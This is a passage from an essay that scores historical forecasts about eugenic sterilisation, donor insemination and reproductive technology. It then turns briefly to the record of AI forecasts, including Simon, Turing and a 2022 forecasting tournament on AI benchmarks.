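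Wellerstein warns that the total is misleadingly precise because many operations went unreported. For Virginia he gives 7,162, while the University of Vermont cites estimates as high as 8,300. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* puts the national figure at almost 70,000 and adds at least 100,000 to 150,000 forced sterilisations under programmes, some of them federally funded. This second figure seems to come from a 1974 court case, in which the judge used it for all the poor patients sterilised with federal money each year. He found that clinics had coerced some of them but could not say how many. Even if all 150,000 had been forced, the combined total would be only 1.5% of Laughlin's plan.

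A forecast that sterilisations would continue at their early rate would have been too low. Eight states had sterilisation laws by 1912, but Van Wagenen reports that little or nothing had happened outside Indiana and California. Indiana stopped after about 125 compulsory vasectomies, when a new governor took office in 1909. California's hospitals had sterilised 220 people in about 19 months, or about 140 a year. At that rate, the country would have reached about 9,000 sterilisations in 65 years. The actual total was seven times as large, and Laughlin's plan called for about 236 times the actual total.

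### Laughlin's forecast after Buck v. Bell

Laughlin's schedule called for more than half a million sterilizations by early 1921, but his own survey found 3,233 nationwide, almost 80% of them in California. Wellerstein explains that Laughlin blamed badly written laws. Courts had struck down five of them, and hospital doctors elsewhere were afraid that patients would sue. Laughlin drafted a model law and pressed for a test case.

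Virginia's 1924 sterilisation law followed a narrower version of Laughlin's model, and officials chose to test it in court with the case of Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster parents had committed her to a state institution. The Supreme Court ruled against her in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared compulsory sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The third generation was Buck's baby daughter, Vivian. *Digital Documents*, the online supplement to Paul Lombardo's history of the case, includes Vivian's school grades, which were average. She once made the honour roll, and she died of an infection at eight.

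Laughlin thought the ruling had ended the "experimental period". According to Cohen's *Imbeciles*, he said Americans would now see eugenic sterilisation as "a reasonable and conservative matter". He attached no conditions or date to this forecast of uptake, and for some years it seemed correct. Hospitals and other institutions sterilised 322 people in 1925 and 2,362 in 1928 and 1929 together, nearly four times as many per year. By 1931, 28 of the 48 states had sterilisation laws. In a 1937 poll for *Fortune* magazine, 66% of Americans supported compulsory sterilisation of "mental defectives".

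The practice remained controversial, however. Catholics were only about 12% of Colorado's population, but they helped defeat four bills in a row. Kentucky's legislature also rejected a bill after the ruling.

Public opinion also had limited influence on the number of operations. California's law let hospital superintendents sterilise patients but did not require them to, and Laughlin called it "ineffective" for that reason. The Sonoma home had sterilised 5,530 people by 1950, while Agnews hospital, which always had considerably more patients, had sterilised 799. The superintendent at Stockton believed that vasectomy improved his patients' minds. California accounted for almost a third of the national total, so a large part of that total depended on the opinions of a few superintendents.

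Sterilisations in California fell sharply after 1949 and almost to zero after 1951, when the legislature rewrote the law, but other states continued. In *And the North Carolina Morons Lived Happily Ever After*, Wilds finds that North Carolina sterilised more than 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, most of them after 1945. She attributes this to the Human Betterment League, which business and professional people in Winston-Salem founded in 1947. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage boy who learned in the 1970s that the state would sterilise him. He objected violently because he wanted children, but then gave up.

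The news of Nazi crimes does not appear to have ended sterilisation in the United States, though many people suppose it did. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) seems to support that belief by reporting that American programmes had sterilised about 60,000 people by the Second World War, but that date is too early. Joseph DeJarnette, a Virginia hospital superintendent who wanted far more operations, put the total at 27,869 at the start of 1938. If his figure and Wellerstein's are both roughly right, more than half of the operations came after that date.

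The law changed even more slowly than practice. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), a case about sterilising criminals, the Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", but it has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*. Virginia repealed its sterilisation law in 1974. Abuses continued even where sterilisation without consent was illegal. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* cites a finding that surgeons sterilised at least 144 women in California prisons without proper consent between 2005 and 2012.

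Laughlin was therefore right about most of the public for a decade or two. His forecast was wrong if he meant that acceptance would last, which is the natural reading of his claim that the experiment was over.

### Britain, Germany and Scandinavia

British eugenicists asked for much less than Laughlin, but they also failed. Their 1931 bill would have allowed only voluntary sterilisation, with the consent of the patient and the family. Aylward and McGuire record that the House of Commons defeated it by 167 votes to 89, and that 130 of the opponents were Labour members. Some doubted that people classed as mentally deficient could meaningfully consent to the operation.

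The Eugenics Society had already dropped Fisher's 17.4% figure from its campaign. It now argued that sterilisation should be available to the poor because the rich could pay for it privately. A government committee recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation in 1934, but no government introduced a bill, and the campaign faded when war began.

Haldane had come close to foreseeing this in *Daedalus*. His imaginary student, looking back from 2073, writes that eugenicists "in certain countries managed to carry a good deal of legislation" and aroused "the most violent opposition and hatred" among the classes they regarded as undesirable parents. Labour's vote fits that description, but the rebellion he imagined in Nebraska never happened, and that state sterilised 902 people.

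Germany went much further. Its law of July 1933 borrowed from Laughlin's model but covered the whole population instead of only people in institutions, and special courts decided each case. Cohen gives 375,000 sterilisation orders, and *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* at least 400,000. Over the roughly eleven years the law was in force, either figure averages about 50 a year for every 100,000 people. Laughlin had calculated that his programme for the United States would eventually need 150, so even a dictatorship averaged only a third of the rate he had proposed.

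The outbreak of war slowed the German sterilisations. By then the regime had begun to murder disabled people, and only its defeat in 1945 ended the programme. At Nuremberg the lawyer for Hitler's physician, Karl Brandt, cited Laughlin's figure of fifteen million in his client's defence. John Bell, the doctor who sterilised Carrie Buck, had written that the German law seemed to point the way to "an eventual worldwide adoption of this idea". Several democracies did adopt it, but it never spread worldwide.

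Denmark passed a law allowing voluntary sterilisation in 1929 and one making it compulsory for "mental defectives" in 1934. Sweden and Norway passed sterilisation laws in 1934, Finland in 1935 and Iceland in 1938. Swedish doctors could recommend sterilisation without the patient's consent from 1935 to 1975, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*. In 2000 a Swedish government inquiry counted about 63,000 operations under Sweden's laws and estimated that some 27,000 had involved force or pressure.

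| Country | Years | Sterilisations | Per 100,000 people in 1940 | How the programme ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No law | A few private operations | Close to 0 | Parliament rejected the bill |
| United States | 1907–1964 | About 64,000 | About 50 | States stopped one by one, some only in the 1970s |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | 375,000 to 400,000 orders | About 560 | Military defeat |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | About 63,000 | About 990 | A new law required the patient's own request |

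The Swedish total includes many women who wanted the operation, often after having several children. But the 27,000 doubtful cases alone come to about 420 per 100,000 people, more than eight times the American figure. Sweden's annual numbers peaked in the late 1940s, when it was widely known what Germany had done. Swedish officials presented the operations as part of a welfare state, and parliament ended them only after the public had come to expect patients to make such decisions themselves.

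Eugenics therefore had a mixed record as a forecast. It failed in Britain, and it fell short of "the greatest social revolution the world has yet known", which Harvey Jordan, a Virginia medical professor, said in 1912 it would bring. But anyone who assumed in 1907 that no government would adopt compulsory sterilisation would have been wrong about Germany, most American states and nearly all of Scandinavia. Eugenicists predicted which laws were possible better than such a person would have. They greatly overestimated how many people those laws would reach and, in most places, how long the laws would last.

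### The same operation by choice

Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries from people who wanted to be sterilised, sent to the Eugenics Society during its campaign between 1930 and 1936. Only nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and wanted to avoid passing on a condition. Others had a wife in poor health or wanted something more reliable than the birth control they could get. One man wrote that he, his wife and all their children were "A1 lives". Many of the correspondents wanted sterilisation as a substitute for birth control, although the Society insisted that it was not one.

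Later figures suggest that they were more typical than the eugenicists. In 1980, the last year of Laughlin's schedule, American surgeons performed roughly a million sterilisations, more than twice the 415,000 he had called for. Most of the patients were adults who already had as many children as they wanted. They came from every class, and the operations did not remove a "lowest tenth". Americans were willing to be sterilised on the scale Laughlin had wanted, provided that they could choose it for their own reasons.

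### How many families use reproductive technology

IVF is now an ordinary way to have a child. American clinics reported 95,860 babies from IVF in 2023, about 2.6% of births in the country. Britain's fertility regulator put the share there at 3.1% that year, up from 1.3% in 2000. Nearly all of these parents used IVF because they could not conceive without help.

Muller's plan depended on donor insemination. British births from donor sperm, including those that also involved IVF, rose from fewer than 900 in 2006 to more than 2,800 in 2019. That was only 0.4% of all births, whereas his 60-point gain within 200 years would have required donor sperm for about 60% of births. Most British donor insemination patients are now single women or women with female partners, who may well prefer a tall or well-educated donor but would need a donor even without that preference.

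Prenatal screening reaches far more people. Denmark has offered every pregnant woman screening for Down syndrome since 2004, and more than 90% accept. About 95% of those who then receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy, compared with roughly two-thirds in the United States.

Testing embryos before pregnancy is common among IVF patients but rare in the general population. Around half of American IVF cycles now include a genetic test, nearly always to check the number of chromosomes. Even if every tested cycle led to a birth, those births would make up little more than 1% of American babies. There is no official count of parents who choose embryos by polygenic score, but they must be a small fraction of that 1%, since the test is expensive and only a few companies sell it.

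### The Spectator's reviewer and the sperm bank

The Spectator's reviewer of *Out of the Night* thought Muller's plan was scientifically possible, and called it "sheer self-deception" to suppose that human resistance alone could prevent it. He wrote that thousands of women in Russia fifteen years earlier would have been "passionately proud to bear Lenin's child", and that the same could happen in Germany in 1936. He expected jealousy and bitter resentment, but pointed out that societies had accepted very different kinds of sexual life as normal. The experiment "may happen", he concluded, "during some of our lifetimes".

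Under a rule that ignores the word "may", the last statement counts as a firm prediction and gets no credit. A reader who was 20 when it appeared would now be 110, so the period the reviewer had in mind is nearly over, and no country has tried the plan. Nazi Germany came closest with the SS's Lebensborn maternity homes, where about 8,000 women gave birth. The homes were mainly for unmarried mothers whose ancestry the SS approved of, and they did not use artificial insemination. The reviewer had thought the plan possible in Germany, but the Nazi government did not attempt it, although it was obsessed with breeding and had little respect for conventional marriage.

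Muller was right that resistance to donor insemination would weaken. But people can accept a technique without wanting to use it as he proposed. Robert Graham's sperm bank was the clearest test of whether they would. Faherty records that Graham gave the sperm to women for free and hoped for thousands of children. In almost 20 years the bank produced just over 200, or about 1 in 350,000 American births. This understates the demand somewhat, because Graham had few donors and accepted only married couples "of good repute". But if Muller's idea had appealed to even 1% of parents, other clinics would have had strong reason to copy the bank.

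The bank's reputation suffered when the public learned that one donor was William Shockley, a Nobel-winning physicist who claimed that Black people were genetically inferior. After the news, Muller's widow asked Graham to remove her husband's name. One of the children, Doron Blake, said at 18 that making genius people "was a screwed-up idea".

### Haldane's rule of acceptance

In *Daedalus*, Haldane proposed as a general rule that a biological invention tends to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual" that people defend without thinking about it. His best example was milk. Anyone who had never heard of dairy farming would be disgusted to learn that people drink a cow's secretions, yet by 1923 the custom seemed so natural that he found something "slightly disgusting" in milking by electricity. Machines now do nearly all the milking in rich countries and hardly anyone minds, so his own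 reaction fits the rule.

The history of contraception also supports the prediction. In 1873 the American government made it a crime to send contraceptives by post, and the bishops of the Anglican Communion still condemned their use in 1920. By the mid-1930s about seven in ten Americans polled by Gallup favoured birth control, and in its recent polls about 90% consider it morally acceptable.

Opinion on IVF changed faster. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought test-tube babies would be against God's will. In 1978, weeks after the first birth, 60% told Gallup they approved. By 2024, 82% called IVF morally acceptable, although only 49% said the same about destroying spare embryos. Many people who had not been persuaded by arguments seem to have changed their minds after a couple who badly wanted a baby had a healthy one.

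Haldane also predicted religious objections. In the student's essay, the pope issues a bull condemning ectogenesis in 1960, and the caliph issues a similar ruling. Pope Pius XII rejected experiments in human IVF as immoral in 1956, and the Catholic Church still opposes it. The forecast about Islam was wrong. Turkey abolished the caliphate in 1924, and in 1980 scholars at Al-Azhar in Cairo, one of the most respected authorities in Sunni Islam, ruled that married couples could use IVF with their own eggs and sperm.

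Embryo selection is at an earlier stage, and opinion depends on the purpose. In a 2024 American survey, Furrer and colleagues found that about three-quarters of people approved of screening embryos for physical disease, but only about a third approved of screening for behavioural traits. In 2023, Meyer and colleagues asked people to imagine they were already having IVF and could test their embryos for free. Some 38% said they would probably do so to improve a child's chance of attending a top college, while 68% would probably pay for a course to prepare the child for the entrance test. Answers about an imaginary choice are weak evidence of what parents will do, but they do show that embryo selection is well past the stage at which nearly everyone finds it perverse.

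The rule has a serious weakness as a forecasting tool because Haldane drew it from inventions that had already succeeded, leaving out practices that people found disgusting and then abandoned. Human cloning has been conceivable since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, yet only about one American in ten finds it morally acceptable. Eugenic sterilisation moved in the opposite direction. Most Americans supported it in 1937, but state governors now apologise for it. A reader in 1923 could usefully have learned from the rule that initial disgust was a poor reason to dismiss a technology, but not which technologies would win acceptance or when.

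Haldane's student also claims that the eugenicists "prepared public opinion for what was to come". Critics of embryo selection now cite the history of eugenics as one of their main objections, which suggests the opposite. The prediction elsewhere in the lecture that the eugenicists' ends would be attained "in a very different manner" has proved more accurate.

### Private aims and public plans

The voluntary practices that spread furthest helped people do something they already wanted to do, whether that was to have a child, to stop having children, or to avoid a serious disease in a child. Muller wanted couples to give up having a child of their own for the sake of the population, and hardly anyone took up his plan. This explains why sperm donation grew among people who needed a donor but not as a means of breeding genius, and why the British public wanted sterilisation for reasons that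 the Eugenics Society rejected.

But the state and the church also influence what parents choose. Danish women decide whether to be screened, but the state pays for the test and offers it routinely in pregnancy care. In Cyprus, where about one person in seven carries the blood disorder thalassaemia, the health service ran a programme to reduce the disease in the whole population. From 1983 the Orthodox Church required couples to show that they had been tested before it would marry them. Births of affected children fell almost to zero within a few years. Most carrier couples still married and then used prenatal testing, and the population-wide programme succeeded because it gave them a way to have healthy children together.

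Voters may also accept for other people what they would refuse for themselves. The Americans who supported compulsory sterilisation in 1937 did not expect to be sterilised, and Swedish voters tolerated their sterilisation law for forty years. The 1937 poll and the IVF polls therefore measure different things. A forecaster needs to ask whether the people who approve of a measure would also be subject to it.

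The largest counterexamples came after the period of these forecasts and had little to do with heredity. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure from officials who had quotas to meet. China carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone, exceeding Laughlin's 65-year total, under its policy of limiting most couples to one or two children. Both governments wanted fewer births overall, and both had officials in almost every village.

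Compulsion on Laughlin's scale was therefore possible, though the American record alone might suggest otherwise. How long it lasted depended partly on whether the people affected could remove the government. Indian voters did so in March 1977, and anger over the sterilisation drive was one of the main reasons. China kept its birth limits, with later changes, for nearly four more decades.

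## Combining the scores and comparing enthusiasts with sceptics

The table lists 18 of the forecasts examined so far in date order. "Right" means even a strict scorer would give full credit, while "partly" means only a lenient scorer would give any credit. "Untested" means the outcome depended on a policy nobody adopted in full or a technique that does not yet exist. A dash means the forecaster made no claim of that kind or gave no checkable reason.

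| Forecaster | Claim | Years allowed | Timing ratio | Feasibility | Uptake or social outcome | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1901 | Armed forces will use aeroplanes by 1950 | 49 | 0.20 to 0.29 | Right | Right | Partly |
| Wells, 1901 | Submarines will be useless in war | No date | None | Wrong | — | — |
| De Vries, 1904 | Botanists will produce mutations at will | No date | None | Partly | — | Wrong |
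| Davenport, 1912 | Segregation would nearly end mental defect | One generation | None | Wrong | Untested | Wrong |
| Laughlin, 1914 | Fifteen million sterilisations would stop the "lowest" tenth reproducing | 65 | None | Partly | Untested | Wrong |
| Punnett, 1917 | Selection would take millennia to make feeble-mindedness very rare | About 8,000 | None | Partly | Untested | Wrong |
| Muller, 1922 | Bacteria and viruses will reveal what genes are | No date | None | Right | — | Right |
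| Haldane, 1923 | First child grown outside the body by 1951 | 28 | At least 3.7, or 2.0 if IVF counts | Partly | Untested | Wrong |
| Haldane, 1923 | An ovarian hormone will treat menopause | No date | None | Right | — | Partly |
| Haldane, 1923 | Light will cost a fiftieth as much | 50 | Above 1 | Right | — | Right |
| Haldane, 1923 | Windmills will power England | 400 | 0.17 | Right | Partly | Partly |
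| Haldane, 1923 | Nuclear energy will probably not pay | No date | None | Wrong | — | — |
| Haldane, 1923 | Some countries will pass eugenic laws and arouse hatred | No date | None | — | Partly | — |
| Laughlin, 1927 | Americans will regard sterilisation as a settled matter | No date | None | — | Partly | — |
| Fisher and others, 1930 | Stopping defectives having children would cut cases by 17% | One generation | None | Partly | Untested | Wrong |
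| Muller, 1935 | Donor insemination could give most people Newton's inborn ability | 100 to 200 | None | Partly | Untested | Partly |
| Cattell, 1937 | Test scores will fall by a point a decade | 10 for each point | None | — | Wrong | Partly |
| The Spectator, 1937 | Falling ability will cause lasting unemployment | No date | None | — | Wrong | Wrong |

The totals depend heavily on how a scorer treats the partial successes.

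| What is scored | Number of claims | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 14 | 5 (36%) | 11 (79%) |
| Uptake or social outcome | 6 | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| Mechanism | 14 | 2 (14%) | 7 (50%) |

The strict and lenient results differ most for the eight feasibility claims about heredity, breeding and birth. One passes under the strict rule and seven pass under the lenient one. If Laughlin's 1914 programme and Muller's plan are read as forecasts of what people would do, they count as two more failures of uptake.

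The sample contains only 18 forecasts, and they are not independent. Haldane made six of them, and Davenport, Punnett and Fisher all relied on the idea of a single gene for feeble-mindedness. The list also favours forecasts that historians found interesting enough to preserve. The percentages therefore describe these 18 claims and cannot be generalised to other forecasts of the period.

### Feasible, late and socially blind?

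An online forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, suggests a pattern to test. After reading many old predictions, its author had the impression that futurists judge feasibility far better than educated opinion of their day, but often expect things too soon. They also seemed to the author to have little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or which inventions will sell.

The table partly supports the claim about feasibility. Seven of the forecasts concern aircraft, submarines, the nature of genes, a hormone treatment, lighting, wind power and nuclear power. Someone who expected no change would have been wrong about all seven, while Wells, Muller and Haldane were right about five. This advantage disappears in forecasts about whole populations. Cattell's forecast of test scores was further from the truth than a forecast of no change, and Davenport's claim fails under his own theory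 of inheritance.

Only four forecasts have a timing ratio. Military aircraft and wind power came earlier than forecast, cheap light came late, and ectogenesis has not come. Including two more of Haldane's missed deadlines, the end of infectious disease by about 1958 (a ratio of at least 2.9) and sugar as cheap as sawdust within a century (at least 1.03), would change the balance from two late and two early to four late and two early. The result therefore depends on which of Haldane's forecasts the scorer includes. One reader of the forum post, citing Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, wrote that too much optimism is the more common error overall, but thought that forecasts from around 1900 had proved far more accurate than those from 1950 to 1970.

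The record on social consequences looks poor, with one clear success in six, but the forum post was about more than uptake. People may adopt a technology as a forecaster expected and then use it for something else. The reader also gave the example of airships, which many authors foresaw long before they flew. Those authors were wrong about nearly everything airships would do, because their usefulness depended on details such as frame strength and wind drag. Haldane's remark that the eugenicists' ends would be attained "in a very different manner" has held up well partly because he did not say what the manner would be.

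A table of forecasts also leaves out developments that nobody forecast. Another reader of the post considered these omissions the more serious failure, citing home computers and antibiotics. None of the 18 forecasts mentions testing newborns for treatable disorders or IVF as a routine treatment for infertility.

### Doubts about how heredity works

Wells approved of breeding better people but thought nobody knew enough to try it. In *The Problem of the Birth Supply*, a chapter of his 1903 book *Mankind in the Making*, he imagined the whole world agreeing to obey a committee set up by Galton and a fellow campaigner. He predicted that the committee would soon leave marriage almost exactly as it was, apart from a very short list of prohibitions. He thought qualities such as beauty, health and ability were combinations of unknown parts. For example, one person may be tall because of long legs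 and another because of a long back, and their child may inherit the short back of the first and the short legs of the second.

This was a good guess about mechanism 15 years before Fisher worked out the mathematics of polygenic traits. But Wells was wrong to think that a breeder must know the parts. The Illinois maize breeders had been selecting for oil content since 1896 without knowing any of the genes involved. Wells also wrote that marrying "ability" to "ability" might produce something less than mediocrity. That can happen in a single family, but it won't happen on average if ability is heritable.

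The American biologist Raymond Pearl made a similar mistake with much better evidence. In *The Biology of Superiority*, Pearl (1927) attacked the belief that "like produces like". At an agricultural station in Maine, breeders had used only the best-laying hens for more than ten years, and average egg production had fallen. When they chose hens by the performance of their offspring instead, production rose and stayed high. Pearl also cited Wilhelm Johannsen's experiments with beans, in which large beans did not necessarily have larger offspring than small ones. However, human populations vary much more genetically than Johannsen's lines, each of which came from one self-fertilised plant and so had almost no genetic differences for selection to act on.

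Pearl then looked up the parents of the 63 philosophers who had at least a page in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He could identify the fathers of 48. Only two of those fathers had an entry of their own, and Pearl concluded that the philosophers came from "just an average lot of human beings".

Pearl's figures do not support that conclusion, because he compared the fathers with the wrong standard. The encyclopaedia had about 15,000 biographical entries. Even if their subjects had come from only 100 million men, which is far too few, an ordinary man's chance of an entry would have been about 1 in 6,700. For the philosophers' fathers it was 1 in 24, about 280 times as high. Wealth and connections could explain much of the difference, so the figures do not show that genius is inherited either.

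In *The Biological Basis of Human Nature* (1930), Jennings explained such results better. Superior parents do have a larger proportion of superior children, but there are so few of them that most superior children have other parents. Jennings also accepted that people could be bred like cattle. A breeder with complete control would have to mate close relatives to reveal hidden recessive genes, stop the affected offspring from having children, and continue for many centuries. He considered the genetics sound but called the practical obstacles "insuperable".

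In *Heredity and Politics* (1938), Haldane used a report from Birmingham to test Cattell's claim in the *Eugenics Review* that about 75% of the children of feeble-minded people were feeble-minded themselves. The report covered 345 schoolchildren with at least one parent who had attended a special school. Only 25 of them, about 7%, were at such schools or due to be examined for one. Cattell replied that he had meant children with two feeble-minded parents. Birmingham had 13 of those. If a single recessive gene caused the condition, all 13 should have been affected, but officials had classed only one as defective and thought a second might be.

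Haldane estimated that sterilising every certified defective would reduce cases in the next generation by about 10%, and noted that other estimates ranged from 5% to 30%. His figure was not far from Fisher's 17%, but he added that the policy would prevent the birth of perhaps ten normal children for every defective one.

### Doubts about what technology could do

Sceptical forecasts did worst on whether something could be done. Two of the three feasibility failures in the table are doubts about submarines and nuclear power, both from writers better known for their enthusiasm. Arthur C. Clarke found more such doubts in To-day and To-morrow, the series that included *Daedalus*. In *Galactic gadgetry* (Times Higher Education, 1995), he lists for amusement its forecasts that physics would reach its limits and that atomic energy would be impossible.

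Wells went too far in 1903 as well. He wrote that he was inclined at times "almost to doubt" whether any disease inevitably passed from parent to child, since doctors had not warned the public about one. In 1872 the American physician George Huntington had described a disease that came close to this, a fatal brain disorder that each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting. Wells also saw no prospect of early advances in the study of heredity, but within ten years Morgan's laboratory had published the first map of genes on a chromosome. His forecast that serious selective breeding would be impossible "for many generations, perhaps" has held for about four generations so far.

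Jennings had a mixed record. He wrote that the only way to get rid of a defective gene was to stop everyone who had it from having children, and that there was no direct way to identify carriers. Carrier tests and embryo testing have since overturned both statements, because a couple who know they are carriers can have children who do not inherit the gene. But he was ahead of his time on treatment. Doctors already gave thyroid hormone and insulin to patients who could not make enough, and he expected that medicine could in principle supply other substances that people lacked because of their genes. He pointed out that patients' descendants would need the same treatment, which is still true of most such disorders.

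Lionel Penrose's doubts have held up best. In *Phenylketonuria*, his inaugural lecture as Galton Professor, Penrose (1946) estimated that about 1 person in 100 in Britain carried the gene for this disorder. He said that eliminating the gene would mean sterilising 1% of the normal population, which "only a lunatic" would propose. He also calculated the risk of an affected child if a patient's healthy brother married an unrelated woman. The brother has a 2 in 3 chance of being a carrier, his wife has a 1 in 100 chance, and two carriers have a 1 in 4 chance of an affected child, so the overall risk is about 1 in 600. Penrose saw no reason to discourage such a marriage. Tests on newborns later showed that the disorder was about five times as common as he thought. This roughly doubles the estimated number of carriers, which strengthens his case against sterilisation.

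Penrose was more pessimistic about treatment than he needed to be. Patients' small heads made him cautious about expecting "anything like a cure", but in 1951 doctors in Birmingham began treating a child with the kind of diet that now prevents most of the damage. He did not claim, however, that what was impossible at the time would stay impossible. He had reported that diet changed the amount of the abnormal acid in patients' urine, and he named deliberate changes to the body's chemistry as a question for research. He also thought that someone might yet find a test for carriers, and researchers reported one in 1956.

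### Doubts about who would be in charge

Bertrand Russell worried more about who would run eugenics than about whether it would work. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) predicted that governments would acquire the right to sterilise people. They would first use it against "imbecility", then extend it to epileptics, consumptives and alcoholics, and eventually treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility. He thought scientists were naive to expect people like themselves to administer the policy. He expected ordinary officials to do it, and thought they might choose prime ministers and bishops to father the next generation.

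Nine years later the German sterilisation law covered both epilepsy and severe alcoholism. Laughlin's 1922 model law had already listed both, along with tuberculosis, blindness, orphanhood and homelessness, so the forecast was less prophetic than it looks. Russell's contribution was taking such lists seriously as a guide to what governments would do. He was right about the officials, as the influence of a few hospital superintendents in California shows. He was mostly wrong about rebels, since the Nazis generally imprisoned or killed their political opponents rather than sterilising them.

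Although Russell distrusted governments, he accepted the eugenicists' biology almost without question. He thought that sterilisation on this scale would increase average intelligence, perhaps greatly in the long run. In *Marriage and Morals* (1929), he himself supported sterilising the mentally defective.

He also suggested that parents might one day choose the sex of their children and that this would probably produce an excess of males. After ultrasound scans made it possible to abort female fetuses selectively, China recorded almost 120 boys for every 100 girls born in the mid-2000s. Parents in Britain and the United States have shown no comparable preference, so the forecast was right only for some countries.

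Jennings gets full credit for his political forecast. He said that no democratic people would let a breeder restrict parenthood to a chosen few, and none has. Wells expected the public to readily obey rules about marriage once science had proved them "up to the hilt", and thought governments should wait until then. Indiana passed its sterilisation law four years later, long before anyone had such proof.

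Haldane saw that the voluntary sterilisation British campaigners wanted might not be voluntary in practice. He cited the case of John Hill, a poor farm labourer in Washington State who had stolen some hams to feed his family. The judge suspended his prison sentence and suggested a vasectomy, and Hill agreed. But Haldane, like Cattell, could be swayed by a popular trend. In the same book he repeated the general belief that the population of England would peak in about 1940 and then decline.

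### Whether readers could have told at the time

Contemporaries could have identified some of the worst forecasts. The Birmingham figures came out in 1933, before Cattell published his 75%. Heron in 1913 and Morgan in 1925 had explained what was wrong with the evidence for a single gene. Some errors could be detected without any knowledge of genetics. Allen describes how Joseph Gilman, who taught in a business school, found flaws in Laughlin's claim that certain nationalities were innately criminal. Laughlin had compared the prison population of 1921 with the census of 1910, although immigration had been heavy in between. He had also ignored that immigrants, like prisoners, were disproportionately young men.

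It is harder to say which signs would have identified the better forecasts. One possible sign is that somebody had already tested the mechanism in the case being forecast. Mendel's work on peas would not count as a test for a forecast about feeble-mindedness, nor would keeping a rabbit embryo alive for a few days count for one about a nine-month pregnancy. Three of the 14 feasibility claims meet this standard: Haldane's on light and on wind, and Muller's on selective breeding. Two of these three were fully right, compared with three of the other 11. But if the five successes were distributed at random, at least two would fall in this group about 27% of the time.

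Distance from a campaign looks like a more promising sign of accuracy. None of the five feasibility claims made in support of a eugenic policy was fully right, while five of the other nine were. Chance alone would produce a split that extreme only about 6% of the time, but testing four signs gives a more than one in five chance that at least one will look this good by luck. Most of the successes outside the campaign also concerned machines, lighting or medicine, which may have been easier to predict. Among claims about heredity, breeding and birth, one of the three made outside a campaign was fully right, as were none of the five made in support of one, which is very little evidence. Campaigners could also be excellent critics. Heron, for example, was a committed eugenicist.

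A stated range, such as Haldane's 5% to 30%, is useful because it makes clear what result would count against the estimates. A slogan such as "practically nothing" hardly does that. Muller's "century or two" is the only range in the table, so the table can't show whether people who give ranges are more often right.

Cattell is the only forecaster in the table who repeated his own measurement, and he published the result although it contradicted him. His willingness to publish failures let other people correct his forecast sooner, though it did not make the forecast any better. Readers usually see this willingness only after a forecast, so it helps more in judging the person's next prediction.

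A much larger sample could settle some of these questions. Suppose forecasts with a certain feature come true 60% of the time and those without it 30%. A scorer would need about 42 independent forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The table has only 14 feasibility claims, made by eight people.

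## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

Almost nobody who made forecasts about heredity before 1940 gave a probability, and many gave no date. Recent forecasts about AI often have both, which makes them easier to score. The earliest AI forecasts were more like Haldane's. In 1957 the American economist Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives a timing ratio of 4.0. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They still can't, so the ratio is already just over 3.

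The British mathematician Alan Turing came closer. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of such conversations. The ratio of actual to predicted time for Turing's forecast is therefore at most about 1.5.

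Later reviewers found that researchers as a whole had been less optimistic than Simon. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, most thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. Luke Muehlhauser concluded in 2016 that hype about AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

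### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 an American research group asked 169 people to forecast AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other risks. Some were specialists, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled.

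Four of these questions concerned AI progress. Three used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
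| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But faster progress across AI would raise all four results, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake about the pace of progress instead of four separate ones. The median superforecaster expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, which gives timing ratios of 0.23 and 0.38.

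The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their error about AI was therefore not part of a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. But assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI questions.

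### Eighteen months of faster progress

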